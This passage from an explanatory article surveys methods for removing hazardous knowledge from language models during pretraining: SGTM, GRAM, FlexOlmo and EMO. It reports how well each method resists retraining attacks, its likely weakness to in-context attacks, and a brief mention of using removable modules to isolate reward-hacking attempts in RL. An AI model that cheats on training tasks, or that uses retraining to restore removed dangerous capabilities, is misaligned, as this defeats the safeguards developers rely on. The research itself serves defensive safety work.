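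Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. The original corpus contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up.

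Some of this resistance might arise because SGTM produces a worse model overall. To check, the researchers compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had the same loss on general knowledge. SGTM still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. However, its biology loss fell faster at the start of retraining, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

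Stricter isolation made biology knowledge easier to remove but also harder to learn. With the settings above, the model had learned biology badly even before deletion, with a shortfall of 85%. A developer therefore could not give trusted users the model before deletion, and everyone else the model after it, and expect the trusted users' version to be good at biology. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology text update some of the shared weights, the shortfall was 30% before deletion and 88% after it.

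### Why unlabelled text can end up in the right place

If the developer had perfect labels, filtering would usually be the better way to produce a single safe model. The main argument for gradient routing is that it can also isolate knowledge from unlabelled text, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

They found an early sign of it in a model with 303 million parameters, where they routed the gradients for the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed the gradients for those tokens.

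They propose that labelled text about viruses first trains the reserved neurons to recognise features of virology. When the model later trains on unlabelled text about viruses, those neurons would also be active and would already improve its predictions. This would leave less error for the other weights to correct, so those weights would learn less about viruses.

Another of their experiments supports this account. They trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to predict stories that mentioned trees or forests. When only some of these stories had labels, gradient routing increased the loss on them more than filtering did, but it also somewhat increased the loss on the other stories. DEMix, a different modular design, failed unless every story had a label. It has one group of neurons for the unwanted stories and another for the rest, and runs only one group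 at a time. The second group therefore has to learn the unlabelled stories about trees without the first.

To measure how well absorption works, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and used SGTM to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. They then asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read, along with all the English, to reach the same loss on Spanish as the SGTM model after deletion. They call the ratio leakage:

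leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. If a filter missed the same text, the leakage would be 1, because the model would learn from it normally.

Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. This is encouraging, because larger models might otherwise learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses. But 64 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and Spanish is an unusually easy target because it has its own vocabulary. A paper on vaccine design, by contrast, shares most of its words and concepts with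 one on making a virus more dangerous.

The gradients also give some direct evidence of absorption. When the researchers turned off all the masks and fed the model new Spanish text, the gradients for the reserved parameters were larger, relative to the parameters' size, than those for the rest. But the other parameters' gradients were only slightly smaller for Spanish than for English, so gradient size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked. The direction of the gradients probably matters too.

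### Several removable modules in one model

SGTM isolates one subject. In July 2026 Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Each layer has its usual MLP, the core, and a much smaller MLP for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

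where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, the other E's are the small modules, and each m is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. After training, a developer can choose a different combination of modules for each user. With four modules there are 16 combinations, all from one training run.

When the model trains on a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module both run. Training always updates the module, and updates the shared parameters, including the core and the attention heads, with probability p_as. When the model trains on general text, training always updates the core, and with probability p_cr it also runs and updates one randomly chosen module. This trains the core to work both with and without the modules.

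A higher p_as improves the model's performance on all topics, including those meant to be removed. In a test on children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 improved performance on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, on a measure where an ordinary model scores 1. Performance on the removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89, or from 0.78 to 0.97 after a little retraining, so the modules gave almost no protection at the highest setting. Roland and colleagues set p_as to 0.5 and p_cr to 0.2 for their main tests on real text.

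The measure they use is the compute ratio,

CR = s(ℓ_model) / s(ℓ_ordinary)

where ℓ is the final loss on a subject and s(ℓ) is the number of training steps an ordinary model needs to reach that loss. Suppose an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and the modified model's final loss on virology matches the ordinary model's loss after 6,000. The compute ratio for virology is then 0.6. The ideal is at least 1 for every subject the model should keep and 0 for every subject it should lose. In practice even a filtered model scores well above 0 on subjects it has never seen, because general text teaches it much of the vocabulary and grammar they use.

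The children's stories allow a detailed comparison in which four topics, such as alien encounters, are restricted. In the adapter method, the developer first trains a model on data without the restricted topics, then adds a LoRA adapter for each. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
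|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results are very close to those of filtering, while retraining almost completely reversed the unlearning. The adapters seem to remove more than filtering does, but this is probably partly because their shared model is also worse at general stories.

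One story prompt describes a boy who wakes to a strange whirring noise outside his home. The GRAM model continued with a small glowing alien when its module for alien encounters was on, and with the boy looking out and seeing tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

Roland and colleagues then used real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each restricted subject. Both GRAM and the adapters nearly matched filtering on both the retained and the removed subjects, using about a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models. Retraining again reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

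With complete labels, GRAM has little advantage over the simpler method of adding adapters to a filtered model. However, switching on several GRAM modules at once did not reduce performance on their subjects, whereas adding several LoRA adapters together generally made the model worse. GRAM also did much better when labels were missing. When the researchers removed half of the labels in a 400-million-parameter experiment, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM ran and trained every module on the unlabelled text, while the other methods had to treat it all as general text. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested this directly.

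### Larger models and stronger attackers

Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the amount of text in proportion, and compared versions that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the lost subjects fell, while performance on general text stayed fairly constant. GRAM and the adapters gave results close to those of filtering at every size, except that GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology at 5 billion parameters. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

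The trend probably occurs because a small model gains mostly general language skills from a specialist text, and it can learn those from other texts. A larger model also learns the specialist content, so it loses more when that text is missing.

Larger models also resisted retraining better, but the experiment doesn't show that they would resist an attacker whose resources grew with the model. The attacker always had about half a million tokens on each removed subject, which was over a fifth of the original training text on that subject for the smallest model but about 0.2% for the largest. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. In-context attacks are another likely weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to them as filtering is.

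All these results measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a proxy for what it can do. A developer can't infer from a compute ratio of 0.6 on cybersecurity whether the model can still find a software flaw. Shilov and colleagues did show that the higher loss after SGTM was spread across many biology tokens rather than caused by a few extremely bad predictions. In a few sample sentences, Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module mainly affected specialist terms such as "fission" rather than ordinary words. Neither group tested whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks.

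Better isolation can't separate knowledge that harmful and harmless tasks both need. For example, the cybersecurity text in the GRAM experiments includes papers on operating systems and networks, so a user without that module would lose help with much ordinary computing. Narrower labels would reduce this loss but might leave more of the dangerous skill in the core. Cloud and colleagues hope that gradient routing can improve this trade-off, but they don't claim that the method can avoid it.

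It is also unclear whether the separation would survive post-training, which updates the shared weights and could rebuild some of what the developer meant to confine to a module. Roland and colleagues did not test this. Researchers at Anthropic worked on both SGTM and GRAM, and the company provided computing power for the scaling experiments. However, Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM in production and expect that using it there would take considerable effort. Gradient routing can also start after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used removable modules to isolate attempts to cheat on training tasks.

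### Experts that can be taken out

Many large models already have separate parts that run only on some inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers use this design mainly to save computation. The experts in an ordinary model tend to specialise in things like prepositions or proper names rather than in subjects, so almost any document uses most of them.

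*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate expert for each dataset. The developer starts with a model trained on public text. The owner of each private dataset then trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public expert, without changing the attention layers or anything else the experts share. Finally, the developer combines the experts in one model. Only one expert has learned from each private dataset, so removing that expert removes the dataset's influence. Neither SGTM nor GRAM can guarantee this.

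The full model had 37 billion parameters, with one public expert and seven others for subjects such as news, mathematics and code. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

However, removing a dataset doesn't necessarily remove a capability. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing, and the full model with all its experts scored 80.7. Taking out the news expert therefore can't remove much of the model's ability to write news, even though it removes everything the model learned from the private news articles. The same would apply to a dangerous skill that the model could also learn from the public text, so a developer would still have to filter that text.

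FlexOlmo requires a label showing which dataset each document belongs to. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) forms groups of experts without such labels. Its model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts in each layer, and uses eight of them for each token. During training, the router selects one pool of experts for each document and picks the experts for every token in the document from that pool. Documents on similar subjects come to use similar pools, and the experts form groups for subjects such as health or politics.

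Wang and colleagues tested the groups by keeping only the experts most relevant to a subject. Accuracy on questions about that subject fell by about 1 percentage point when they kept a quarter of the experts and by about 3 points when they kept an eighth. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost about 10 and 15 points in the same tests.

These results show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but not that the model needs that group. Even if the model can answer biology questions using only 32 experts, the other 96 may still contain much of the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for risky subjects, but they did not test how much knowledge would remain afterwards or how quickly retraining would restore the rest.
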